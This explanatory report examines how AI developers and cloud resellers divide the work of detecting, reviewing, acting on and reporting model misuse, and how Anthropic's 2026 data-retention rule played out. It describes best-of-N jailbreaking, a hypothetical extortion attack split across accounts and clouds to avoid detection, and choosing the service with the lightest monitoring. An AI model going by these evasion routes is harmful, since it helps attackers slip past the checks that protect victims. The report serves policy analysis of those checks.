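# Who detects and reports misuse when one company trains an AI model and another serves it

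## What is divided when one company trains a model and another serves it?

Many organisations that use a large AI model get it from a cloud company that did not train it. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly, but customers can also reach them through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The same clouds sell access to OpenAI's models. Customers use the clouds mostly for practical reasons. A bank or a hospital often already has an account with one of them, with staff logins, access rules and a spending commitment in place, and can add the model to its existing bill.

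The model developer is the company that trains a model and controls its release. The cloud reseller is the cloud company that offers customers access to the model. The inference operator is the company that runs the model and handles whatever customers send and receive. Either the developer or the reseller can be the inference operator.

The split causes trouble when someone misuses a model, meaning they use it in a way that breaks the law or the usage policy of the developer or the reseller. If Anthropic sells Claude directly to a person who writes ransomware with it, only Anthropic can detect it. When a reseller is involved, one company may hold the text of the requests while the other knows who is paying for them. One company may also have written a rule whose violations only the other can see.

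### What there is to hold

A model consists of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Inference is running those weights on a computer to answer a request. The customer sends a prompt and gets an output. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a prompt can also include standing instructions from an application's builder and material the application has retrieved. The models are stateless, meaning they store neither prompts nor outputs, so any lasting record of a conversation is saved by the software around the model.

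Some logs contain the full text of prompts and outputs, while others record only the time, the model, the customer and the amount of text. Classifiers are separate programs, usually machine-learning models too, that score text for signs of harm. Some score each request as it arrives and can block it, while others score stored text later. Account data includes the customer's name and email address, how its staff log in and how it pays.

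The developer always has the weights, and a reseller that runs the model gets a copy. The inference operator normally holds the prompts, outputs and classifier results. The reseller holds at least some of the account data, since it bills the customer.

### Three ways of serving the same model

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for models from many developers, is the clearest case of a reseller running the model itself. AWS keeps a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each AWS region, and copies the developer's model into it after delivery. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns these accounts and developers cannot access them, so developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. A Bedrock customer does not need an account with Anthropic, so Anthropic may have nothing to suspend. Google Cloud similarly sells a "Google managed" version of Claude,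 for which Google operates the service, sends the invoice and governs the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

A developer whose model is served by another company can sometimes still see part of how it is used. Google Cloud says that both it and the developer run automated tools over the logged data for models it labels "Advanced AI", which come with stricter monitoring. Microsoft does not share prompts and outputs with the other developers whose models it hosts in its catalogue, but it may give them customers' contact details and usage volumes, so they can learn who their heavy users are without learning what those customers use the models for.

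In the "Hosted on Azure" version of Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building with AI models, Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's infrastructure. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the operator of the inference and as the data processor, the data-protection term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, retained prompts and outputs stay on Azure, including those that Anthropic's safety systems flag for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. The location of a stored prompt therefore does not reliably show who may read it. Google Cloud has a similar "Anthropic managed" version, whose inference runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

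A reseller can also sell a model without running it. Foundry's other version of Claude, "Hosted on Anthropic", runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handles login and billing. This version includes every Claude model on Foundry, while the Azure-hosted version has only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models and lacks the most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the model | Infrastructure | Who bills |
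|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller runs the model | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Developer runs it on the reseller's hardware | Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Reseller only sells and bills | Claude in Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |

A product can move from one row to another without changing its name. When AWS (2026) launched Claude Platform on AWS in May, it told customers that Anthropic operated the service and processed their data outside the AWS security boundary. Anthropic still operates the service, but workspaces created since 18 September 2026 run on AWS infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic may still use machines elsewhere for older workspaces.

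On that platform, AWS handles identity and billing, while Anthropic handles prompts and outputs. Anthropic also collects an organisation's name, country and intended use at sign-up. Every response carries two identifiers, one for AWS's records and one for Anthropic's support staff. Following a suspicious request through both companies requires matching the two identifiers.

### Six tasks inside "safety responsibility"

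A company that says it takes responsibility for safety could mean several different jobs, and two companies can share them out in almost any combination. It helps to keep six apart:

1. Setting the usage rules that customers must follow.
2. Detecting possible breaches of those rules.
3. Reviewing what detection turns up, to decide whether it is a real breach.
4. Acting against the account, from a warning to permanent removal.
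5. Telling the other company.
6. Reporting to an authority, such as the police or a regulator.

Abuse monitoring is the usual name for the automated and sometimes human checking of prompts and outputs for misuse, which covers detection and much of review. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes in unusual detail how this worked in 2025 for the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure. Classifiers score prompts and outputs for severity. Other software then tracks how often a customer's harmful content turns up over time, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model past its safeguards). A language model may check a sample of the flagged material. If the result is too uncertain or this check is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the material on a secured workstation after a manager approves access.

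In that last step, human review, a person reads stored prompts and outputs, usually after a classifier has flagged them. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft can then suspend the customer's account. It lists no further steps, such as telling OpenAI or reporting the abuse to an authority.

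A single task can also be divided between the two companies. AWS says some developers require human review as a condition of offering their models on Bedrock, but AWS staff do the review, and the developer has to rely on them because it does not see the content.

### Why the older cloud model does not fit

Cloud companies had a standard way of dividing duties with customers before they sold access to AI models. Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud company secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server on Amazon EC2 has to patch the operating system and configure the firewall. If it only stores files in Amazon S3, AWS manages the operating system, and the customer manages its data,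 encryption options and access permissions.

AWS applies the shared responsibility model to data protection in Bedrock, where it works reasonably well. But it divides responsibility only between AWS and the customer, leaving out a developer such as Anthropic. Anthropic does not run Bedrock's infrastructure, and it does not own or have access to what customers put there, though it trained the AI model and wants customers to follow its usage policy.

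A deeper mismatch is that shared responsibility presumes a customer that wants to be secure, while in a misuse case the customer may be the one doing the harm. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and generate with it. This rule is sensible for an honest company with a badly behaved user, but it does nothing against someone who opened the account to commit a crime.

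Stolen logins fall somewhere between those cases, because a dishonest person is using an honest customer's account. Under the shared model, the customer is responsible for protecting its logins, but it may not know when one has been stolen. Anthropic has said that some instances of misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials and were hard to detect without monitoring traffic, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

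Customers have also learned from cloud security to value a cloud company that cannot look at their data. AWS advertises Bedrock as having "zero operator access" but must make an exception for abuse detection.

### Why detection depends on storage

Many business customers do not want their prompts and outputs stored, even if the operator promises that nobody will look at them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the operator stores neither after it has answered a request. Customers cannot assume that they have ZDR. Google keeps customer data for limited periods in some situations, so Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* has a section on "achieving" it. Some monitoring continues under ZDR, but nobody can review the text later because it is not stored. Where Anthropic allows ZDR for its most capable models, its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement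 systems still apply, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

A real-time classifier checks one request and any earlier conversation included with it. This is enough to catch a plain request for a nerve-agent recipe, but it is much less useful when the warning sign is repetition across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each failed attempt may look like a badly worded question, but the series is easy to recognise if the system still has the earlier attempts.

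Other misuse involves neither repetition nor any one request that is bad by itself. Anthropic says state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns can be detected only when classifiers look across many requests. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour" and that OpenAI had reached the same conclusion, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

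Both companies have an interest in this argument, and Anthropic's article gives no figures for how much misuse would go undetected without stored text. Microsoft makes the more cautious claim that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Still, the basic point seems hard to dispute, since software cannot compare a request with one that no longer exists in any form.

How much an operator needs to keep is less settled. It could keep a running count of classifier scores and delete the text. That would reveal a burst of near-misses from one account, but it would miss a series of requests that each score low, and a reviewer would have nothing to read. Keeping only flagged requests has a similar weakness, because requests that looked harmless are deleted before anyone knows they mattered. For one version of its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google Cloud stores logs in the customer's own environment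 for up to 30 days and uses software to turn them into anonymised "shingles" (short, overlapping text fragments that make near-copies easy to spot). Anthropic chose to keep all prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, a rule many business customers resisted in 2026.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and cannot alter the log that records their access. The scanning software still has to read the text, and even that is too much access for some customers.

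A hypothetical case shows how much storing requests helps detect misuse. A man who plans to extort a hospital opens two Bedrock accounts under different names. He also buys a stolen login to a software company's Foundry account, which uses the version of the service that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. He asks Claude to explain a published flaw in a remote-access product from one Bedrock account. He uses the other to request a script that sorts patient records by sensitivity, claiming it is for a privacy audit. He then uses the stolen login to request a firm letter that sets a deadline for payment. Administrators, auditors and lawyers routinely make requests like these.

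If nobody stores the traffic, nobody can connect the requests. If AWS stores its share, it might link the two Bedrock accounts by their timing or network address and find the flaw and the patient records together, but it would not have the letter. Anthropic would have the letter, under the name of a respectable software company, but neither of the other requests. Microsoft would have a billing record for a customer in good standing. The software company might find the strange request in its own logs if it followed Anthropic's advice to keep them for at least 30 days and somebody thought to look. Seeing the whole attack would require both AWS's and Anthropic's records, so one company would have to tell the other about a customer who had done very little according to the first company's records.

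## What do the cloud contracts say about who looks for misuse?

Contracts partly determine whether anyone at AWS or Anthropic would examine the extortionist's requests, and what either company could tell the other. A single request can fall under three contracts. The customer has one with the reseller and often another with the developer, and the two companies have one with each other. Resellers and developers publish most of the terms they ask customers to accept, along with documentation that fills in the details, but they rarely publish their agreements with each other.

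The monitoring clauses in the customer contracts are mainly there to get the customer's permission, so they use the word "may" a lot. AWS "may" use automated detection on Bedrock and "may" suspend a customer. Google "may" log suspicious prompts. These clauses protect a company against complaints that it looked at private data, but they give nobody grounds to complain that it failed to look for misuse, least of all the hospital in the example, which is not a party to any of these contracts. The firmer commitments are mostly about storage. For example, Google Cloud tells customers that it will log every prompt and response for certain models.

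### Whose rules the customer accepts

AWS checks Bedrock traffic against its own rules and those of the model's developer. The developer's rules often come in a separate licence. AWS does not sell every model on Bedrock, according to its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic sells Claude there, though AWS runs the model and bills customers. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained, and customers accept Alibaba's licences for them.

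Anthropic therefore has a contract with Bedrock customers whose prompts it cannot see. Under its commercial terms for Bedrock, dated August 2025, customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use Claude. They must promptly tell Anthropic if they think someone has broken into their account. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the policy.

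These contractual powers are substantial, but Anthropic needs a reason to use them. Because it cannot read Bedrock traffic, it has to rely on other sources, such as a tip from AWS or a complaint from a victim. Anthropic would probably also need AWS's help to cut the customer off, because AWS controls the account, and the Bedrock terms do not explain how that would work. Anthropic's earlier terms for Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, were more explicit and reserved the right to require Google to suspend a customer (Anthropic, 2024).

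The arrangement for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is different. In its guide to the service, OpenAI tells customers that Amazon's commercial terms apply and that AWS manages access to the models. Google Cloud's arrangement for Claude is closer to the one for Claude on Bedrock. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms, and Google uses its own monitoring to enforce them. For the models that Microsoft sells itself, including OpenAI's, Microsoft permits any use that complies with its product terms and code of conduct.

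### Bedrock: software checks, but people rarely read

Developers cannot enter the isolated accounts in which AWS runs their models, so detection on Bedrock falls to AWS. How much text AWS has available for this depends on the model and on a setting that the customer controls. AWS's *Data retention* says that in the "none" mode, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage. In "default", AWS follows the rule for that model. The "aws_review" mode also lets AWS employees read stored text. The "provider_data_share" mode lets AWS send text to the developer, but AWS calls it a legacy setting and sends nothing.

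Bedrock uses the project's setting if there is one, or else the setting for the customer's account in that region. If neither is set, it uses the model's default. When the setting that applies is stricter than the model allows, Bedrock refuses the request rather than override the customer's privacy policy. An administrator can lock the setting so that nobody else in the organisation can loosen it.

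The effect varies a lot between models. Customers can use the strictest mode with Claude Opus 4.8, and AWS stores none of that model's traffic in any mode. When a classifier flags traffic to any OpenAI model except four in the gpt-oss family, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Fable models under a rule that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

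AWS employees read stored text only where the developer requires human review, which currently applies to just the Fable models. If a classifier flags a request to an OpenAI model, nobody at AWS reads it unless the system detects possible child abuse imagery. Nobody at OpenAI reads it either, because AWS does not share the text. Review probably requires more judgement than any of the other five tasks, but software does nearly all of it for OpenAI models.

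After detecting a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask how it is using Bedrock. If the customer breaks the rules or does not answer, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock. The customer's answer is therefore important evidence. An honest company with a badly behaved user will probably investigate and reply. A criminal could lie, perhaps by claiming to be testing a client's defences, and AWS does not explain how it would check that claim if nobody reads the prompts. If a thief is using a stolen login, the email goes to the address on the victim's account. AWS advises customers to monitor that mailbox, but some surely do not.

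The 30-day store also contains only traffic that a classifier has flagged. It would be little help in the hospital case, where each request looked harmless by itself. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to keep even the flagged traffic. AWS decides these requests for each account and each model "in coordination with the model provider" (the developer). OpenAI may therefore help decide which customers get zero data retention, although it cannot see what any of them send.

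In June 2026, AWS told customers that it might compile "classifier metrics" and share them with developers. Its classifiers assign text a type of harm and a level of confidence, so the metrics would presumably show how often each type turned up. AWS did not specify whether it meant figures for each customer, which a developer could use to decide which accounts to ask about, or totals for a whole model, which would mostly show how well the classifiers were working. By November, AWS had removed this statement. It may have stopped sharing the metrics, or it may still share them without telling customers.

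### Google's exemption for large customers

Google Cloud has three levels of monitoring. The ordinary level covers most of Google's own models. Classifiers look for signs of abuse, and if they find something that needs investigation, Google may log prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. Authorised employees may read the logged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or recurs, Google may suspend or end the customer's access.

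Google's ordinary logging applies only to customers on the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, the separate contract that large organisations typically sign, are exempt by default, so Google's employees have no log to read. The exemption depends on the type of contract, not on the risk of misuse. A large company may well be less likely to write ransomware than an unknown customer paying by credit card, but its logins are valuable to attackers, and Anthropic has reported misuse involving stolen enterprise logins.

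An intermediate level applies to "Google Frontier Models", currently only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log both prompts and responses. Its employees may read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms, but master-agreement customers are again exempt by default. The model's name suggests that it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than the standard version. If so, someone who stole a large company's login could misuse the model extensively without anyone at Google reading a prompt.

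Google reserves its strictest monitoring for models from other developers that it labels "Advanced AI". The label covers every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and every version of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It also covers Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5, but only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Before anyone can use one of these models in a project, someone authorised to bind the organisation must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. Google then logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier flags them.

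The master-agreement exemption almost certainly does not apply under the Addendum. The Addendum amends whatever agreement the customer already has with Google, including a master agreement. By accepting it, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account and to review them, with human reviewers where necessary. This instruction applies "regardless of any previous elections or permissions". If the Addendum conflicts with the rest of the agreement over Advanced AI, the Addendum prevails. Google's documentation supports this reading because it describes the exemption for the two less strict levels but not for Advanced AI.

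A bank with a master agreement would therefore keep its exemption for ordinary Gemini models but lose it in any project where it turned on Fable or Astra. The bank could avoid this if Google agreed in writing to different terms, and some banks may already have such an exception in unpublished contracts. Some developers also offer zero data retention for particular models, and the Addendum does not apply to projects the developer approves for it.

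It is not entirely clear how the developers' automated tools access the logged text. In the Addendum, the customer gives its instruction to Google, with no mention of developers. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google separately requires customers to enable sharing of their prompts and responses with Anthropic, but it lists no matching requirement for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's tools might run inside Google's systems without anyone at OpenAI seeing the text, or OpenAI might receive the text under another agreement. Google mentions only its own employees when it describes who reads flagged prompts and contacts the customer.

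Google does not clearly say which monitoring rules cover ordinary use of Claude Opus or Sonnet. It places that use outside the Addendum, but describes its ordinary monitoring under a heading about Google's own models. Some of that monitoring presumably applies, because Google uses it to enforce Anthropic's terms. Still, a customer could not easily tell whether Google might keep the customer's prompts for 90 days or not at all.

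Some organisations buy Google Cloud from another company, such as a consultancy, which adds a fourth party to the arrangement. The Addendum requires this intermediary to impose equivalent obligations on its own customers and to give Google the right to enforce them directly, so Google's monitoring rights extend down the chain of sellers. The Addendum has no comparable terms on what Google owes the developer at the top of the chain.

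### Microsoft's catalogue has more than one monitor

Microsoft monitors the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's, using the classifiers and occasional human review described earlier. Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which can include turning the monitoring off. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. It may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

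Microsoft has a separate application for turning off its "guardrails", the filters that screen prompts and outputs for harmful content. Any customer can change how sensitive the filters are, but turning them partly or fully off requires approval. A customer, such as a company that tests security software, could apply to have both the filters and the monitoring turned off. If Microsoft approved both requests in full, it would have no filter to block a dangerous request to the OpenAI model and no monitoring to detect it afterwards. Microsoft presumably grants this only to customers it knows well. It sets the eligibility criteria itself and does not mention asking OpenAI. AWS consults the developer about zero data retention, and Google requires the developer's approval.

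Microsoft's published checks are less extensive for models that it hosts on behalf of other developers. In its documentation for the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft says that software screens prompts and outputs in real time if content filtering is on. Microsoft says it gives developers contact details and usage volumes so that they can contact customers about the model, which seems to be more for sales than for safety. Customers can also run some catalogue models on virtual machines that they manage, or download a model and run it elsewhere. Microsoft makes customers responsible for how they process data with a downloaded model, and nobody else can monitor that use if they run the model on their own computers.

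With Claude in Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic runs the model and reviews what its own safety systems flag. As on Claude Platform on AWS, each response carries two identifiers, one for each company, but Anthropic mentions using them only for debugging and support.

The choice of operator matters to customers. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* collected reactions in mid-2026, when Claude became generally available on Foundry. One commenter said a client, a big Dutch bank, would not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. Another expected German companies to object to Anthropic being the operator, and said OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved. InfoQ read Microsoft's documentation to mean that content could leave Azure if the safeguards flagged it for Anthropic's review. Anthropic now says it stores flagged content from the Azure-hosted version on Azure.

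A few comments on LinkedIn and Reddit may not represent customers in general, and most of these people were worried about data leaving Europe rather than about safety review. Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude at the time. But the comments suggest that some customers would rather buy a model whose developer cannot see their data, which is a commercial problem for developers that want to look for misuse themselves.

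### One model can get several levels of scrutiny

All three clouds sell OpenAI's models, but they handle suspicious requests differently. If a customer sends one to GPT Sol on Bedrock, AWS keeps it only if a classifier flags it, and AWS employees would not normally read it. If the customer uses Google Cloud instead, Google keeps the request whether or not a classifier flags it, Google's tools and the developer's can scan it, and a Google employee may read it after a flag. For the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells on Azure, Microsoft's software scores the text and a Microsoft employee may read it, unless the customer has permission to modify the monitoring.

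Data handling for Claude Opus 4.8 also varies by cloud. AWS stores none of the model's Bedrock traffic, while Anthropic keeps flagged content from Foundry for review.

Anyone planning misuse could compare these terms and choose the service with the lightest checks. The terms don't show whether people do this, and AWS may run automated checks as requests arrive, even on Bedrock. But strict monitoring on one cloud is less useful to a developer if another cloud sells the same model with lighter monitoring.

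### What the developers disclaim

In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers accept that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms through which they buy Claude, or for other services from the companies that run them. AWS's abuse detection is part of Bedrock, so the disclaimer seems to cover it. If AWS missed misuse or suspended a customer by mistake, the customer would have trouble holding Anthropic responsible under this contract. But the clause binds only the customer, so it does not settle what Anthropic might owe a victim of misuse.

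Anthropic states that it has no technical access to customers' prompts and outputs on Bedrock and Vertex AI, which it names as the platforms where the cloud company hosts Claude. Its *Service Specific Terms* of June 2026 included no exception to this statement. By late July, Anthropic had added one for Covered Models, its term for models with mandatory data retention and safety review. Customers who use these models agree that Anthropic may keep and review their prompts and outputs, even if it had earlier promised them zero data retention.

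Customers who use a Covered Model through Bedrock or Vertex AI also agree that Anthropic will process their data on their behalf, and the public terms require them to confirm this to the cloud company. This is an odd way to pass on the information, since Anthropic and the cloud company already do business with each other.

Anthropic currently can't use its right to review on Bedrock, because AWS passes it no text. It has more to review on Google Cloud, where customers must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with it. A customer who read only Anthropic's terms would therefore get the wrong idea of who might read its prompts.

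Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells models on Bedrock, makes a similar disclaimer. Under its terms, it is not responsible for the reseller's service, and it receives figures such as usage volumes from the reseller but sees no customer data except when it provides support. However, it asks for more help from customers, who must notify it immediately if one of their users breaks the terms and must follow its instructions, which may include cutting that user off. This could help when an honest company discovers a dishonest user, but a customer that is misusing the model is unlikely to report itself.

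OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain no disclaimer about cloud platforms and no clause on who monitors models that another company resells. The closest provision keeps OpenAI's usage restrictions in force for software that customers install on their own systems or in a private cloud. OpenAI may have left resellers out because Amazon's terms govern OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Microsoft's terms govern them on Azure. It may also cover the subject in another agreement. The lack of a disclaimer does not mean that OpenAI has accepted responsibility for monitoring on those clouds.

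### Who has to tell whom

None of these published terms obliges either the reseller or the developer to tell the other when it finds someone misusing the developer's model. The express duties to notify fall on customers. For example, a Bedrock customer must tell Anthropic about a compromised account.

Cloud companies share some information that could help developers detect misuse. Google gives Anthropic the text of certain traffic, and Microsoft may give developers contact details and usage volumes. Under its 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic received usage data without prompts or outputs, partly to check that customers were following its policy. Usage volumes can reveal some kinds of misuse, such as a customer collecting enormous numbers of answers to train a rival model, but not a single request for a ransom letter.

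Getting the text is in some ways better than getting a warning, because the developer can run its own classifiers on it. But the text doesn't include what the reseller learned afterwards. Suppose Google questions a Fable customer, finds the answers implausible and closes the account. Anthropic may have all of the customer's prompts without knowing that Google thought the customer was lying. If the same person then signs up for Claude somewhere else, Anthropic has less reason to be suspicious than it would if Google had shared its conclusion.

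The contracts may even discourage Anthropic from warning a cloud company about suspected misuse. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know, or when the law requires it, in which case it must normally tell the customer. The terms contain no express exception for such warnings. AWS might count as an agent for some purposes, and Anthropic could perhaps name a suspicious account without sharing any prompts or outputs. But a cautious lawyer would have reasons to hesitate before letting Anthropic send AWS a customer's prompts.

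The terms contain even less about reporting misuse to an authority. AWS says it may report apparent child sexual abuse material. None of these terms commits any of the companies to contact the police or a regulator about extortion, hacking or weapons, so a duty to do so would have to come from law.

### What the unpublished agreements might contain

The agreements between the companies could include a duty to notify, but they are largely unpublished. Public documents suggest some of their terms. AWS must have agreed on human review with the developers that require it on Bedrock, and they must also have a procedure for jointly deciding which customers get zero data retention. Anthropic once had the right to make Google suspend a Vertex AI customer. That right was presumably also in Anthropic's agreement with Google, since a contract with the customer could not bind Google.

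Outsiders cannot tell whether AWS informs Anthropic when AWS's reviewers confirm a breach of Anthropic's policy or, if it does, how quickly and whether it names the customer. They also cannot tell which company's reading of the policy prevails in a borderline case, such as a security company asking for a working exploit, or whether Anthropic can inspect AWS's reviews to make sure they happen. The two companies may have settled these questions in an unpublished contract or left them to informal contact between employees, since the published terms are consistent with both.

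Even if a private clause were well drafted, a victim would not know it existed, and the companies could weaken it without anyone else noticing. AWS removed its sentence about classifier metrics, and outsiders could see the change only because the sentence had been public.

The table sets out how four arrangements divide the six tasks, judging only by what the companies have published.

| Task | OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Advanced AI on Google Cloud | OpenAI models that Microsoft sells | Claude in Microsoft Foundry |
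|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | AWS and OpenAI | Google and the developer | Microsoft | Anthropic, alongside Microsoft's marketplace policies |
| Detecting possible breaches | AWS's software | Google's and the developer's software | Microsoft's software, unless the customer has approval to turn it off | Anthropic's software |
| Reviewing them | AWS's software; employees only for suspected child abuse imagery | Google employees may read flagged text | Microsoft employees may read flagged text, unless the customer has modified monitoring | Anthropic |
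| Acting against the customer | AWS may question and suspend | Google may question and suspend | Microsoft may question and suspend | Foundry documentation does not specify |
| Telling the other company | No published duty | No published duty, but customers must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic | No published duty | No published duty |
| Reporting to an authority | AWS may report child abuse material; no other commitment | No commitment in these terms | No commitment in these terms | No commitment in these terms |

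## What happened when Anthropic required monitoring on every cloud?

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to require 30 days of text storage and safety review for its most capable models, wherever customers bought them. By late November, after a shutdown and months of complaints, it was letting eligible business customers store the text and handle the alerts themselves.

Anthropic seems to have planned the rule for some time. By 2 April, it had completed an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic conceded that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic added that the policy put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

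### Fable and Mythos arrive with conditions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. Fable went on general sale, while only a small group of vetted customers could use Mythos. If a request to Fable in a sensitive field looked harmful, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

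Anthropic now labels versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both as Covered Models, according to its *API and data retention*. The text is deleted automatically after the 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires longer storage.

Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule mattered to organisations with zero data retention, and Bedrock customers had come to expect something close to that. On 3 June, AWS was still telling Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated, that Bedrock did not store their prompts and outputs, and that nobody could read them.

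Six days later, customers who wanted to use Fable or Mythos on Bedrock had to choose the "provider_data_share" setting, which let AWS keep their text and share it with Anthropic. In its launch announcement, AWS said that Anthropic required human review as well as storage, and warned customers that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

Anthropic, however, said in its own support article that retained Bedrock data stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that the two statements could both be true if the text stayed on AWS's machines and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers accessed it there. He complained that neither company had given customers a direct answer in writing.

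Either way, Anthropic had a better chance than any other company of spotting an attack spread across several customers or clouds, because it already handled the text on the services it ran itself and now had access to Bedrock's Fable traffic too. If the extortionist in the hospital example had sent all his requests to Fable, Anthropic could have compared those from his two Bedrock accounts with the one from the stolen Foundry login. Neither company has said whether Anthropic's classifiers made such comparisons.

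The extortionist could also have avoided the rule by choosing an older model. The rule did not cover all traffic from Fable customers either. AWS explained in June that when Fable's safety classifier declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Opus's rules applied to that answer, so Bedrock neither kept it nor shared it with Anthropic. Anthropic presumably still had the original request, but it could not see how much help the customer had received.

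### Customers object to the reader and to the launch

Farris's main complaint was that AWS had given up its neutrality. Companies used Bedrock because AWS promised that no model developer would see their data. Without that promise, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

He also expected a lot of legal work. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for another company that is itself handling it for the customer. Customers would have to amend data-protection agreements, update their lists of sub-processors and reconsider their legal basis for each use of the models.

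InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected similar reactions from users. A German practitioner called the requirement a "deal breaker". A user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US law requires before an outside company handles patient records. The user had one with AWS, but it might not cover Anthropic.

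One Reddit commenter defended the policy by saying that Anthropic wanted the data for safety review, not for training. That addresses a common fear about AI companies, but a hospital still needs a contract with anyone who handles its patients' records, whatever their purpose.

Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the data is stored abroad. This objection seems weaker than the others because AWS is also a US company, so the law already covered Bedrock data. Sharing the data would, however, let authorities demand it from a second company.

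Farris was angriest about how AWS launched the setting. AWS introduced it at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. Any employee or program with the right key could turn it on for a whole account with one command. In CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, the change could appear under a different source from ordinary Bedrock events, so a customer's security tools might miss it. Administrators could block the setting across an organisation with an AWS policy, but according to Farris, AWS published the instructions only after the launch.

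These last complaints have little to do with whether retention catches attackers. AWS could have avoided most of them by announcing the setting a few weeks earlier.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that customers had only objected to who did the review, never to review itself. This fits many regulated firms, whose rules limit who may read privileged legal files or unpublished financial information, but not all customers. Farris wanted text kept away from developers altogether, and other customers worried about where the data went.

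CX Today reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This overstates the legal problem, because the GDPR allows companies to store personal data if they have a lawful basis and meet its other conditions. But a firm's own rules or its contracts with clients could easily prevent it from letting another company hold the clients' data.

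### A government order reaches AWS through Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS added a note to its announcement saying that Anthropic, citing a US government export-control directive, had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. The other models on Bedrock, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

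By this account, the government directed Anthropic, Anthropic asked AWS, and AWS cut off the customers. Anthropic could not have cut them off itself on Bedrock, because AWS controls the accounts that hold developers' models. On a service that Anthropic runs, it can stop answering requests. A developer that has to withdraw a model therefore depends on every reseller that runs a copy, and some customers can keep using it until the last reseller acts.

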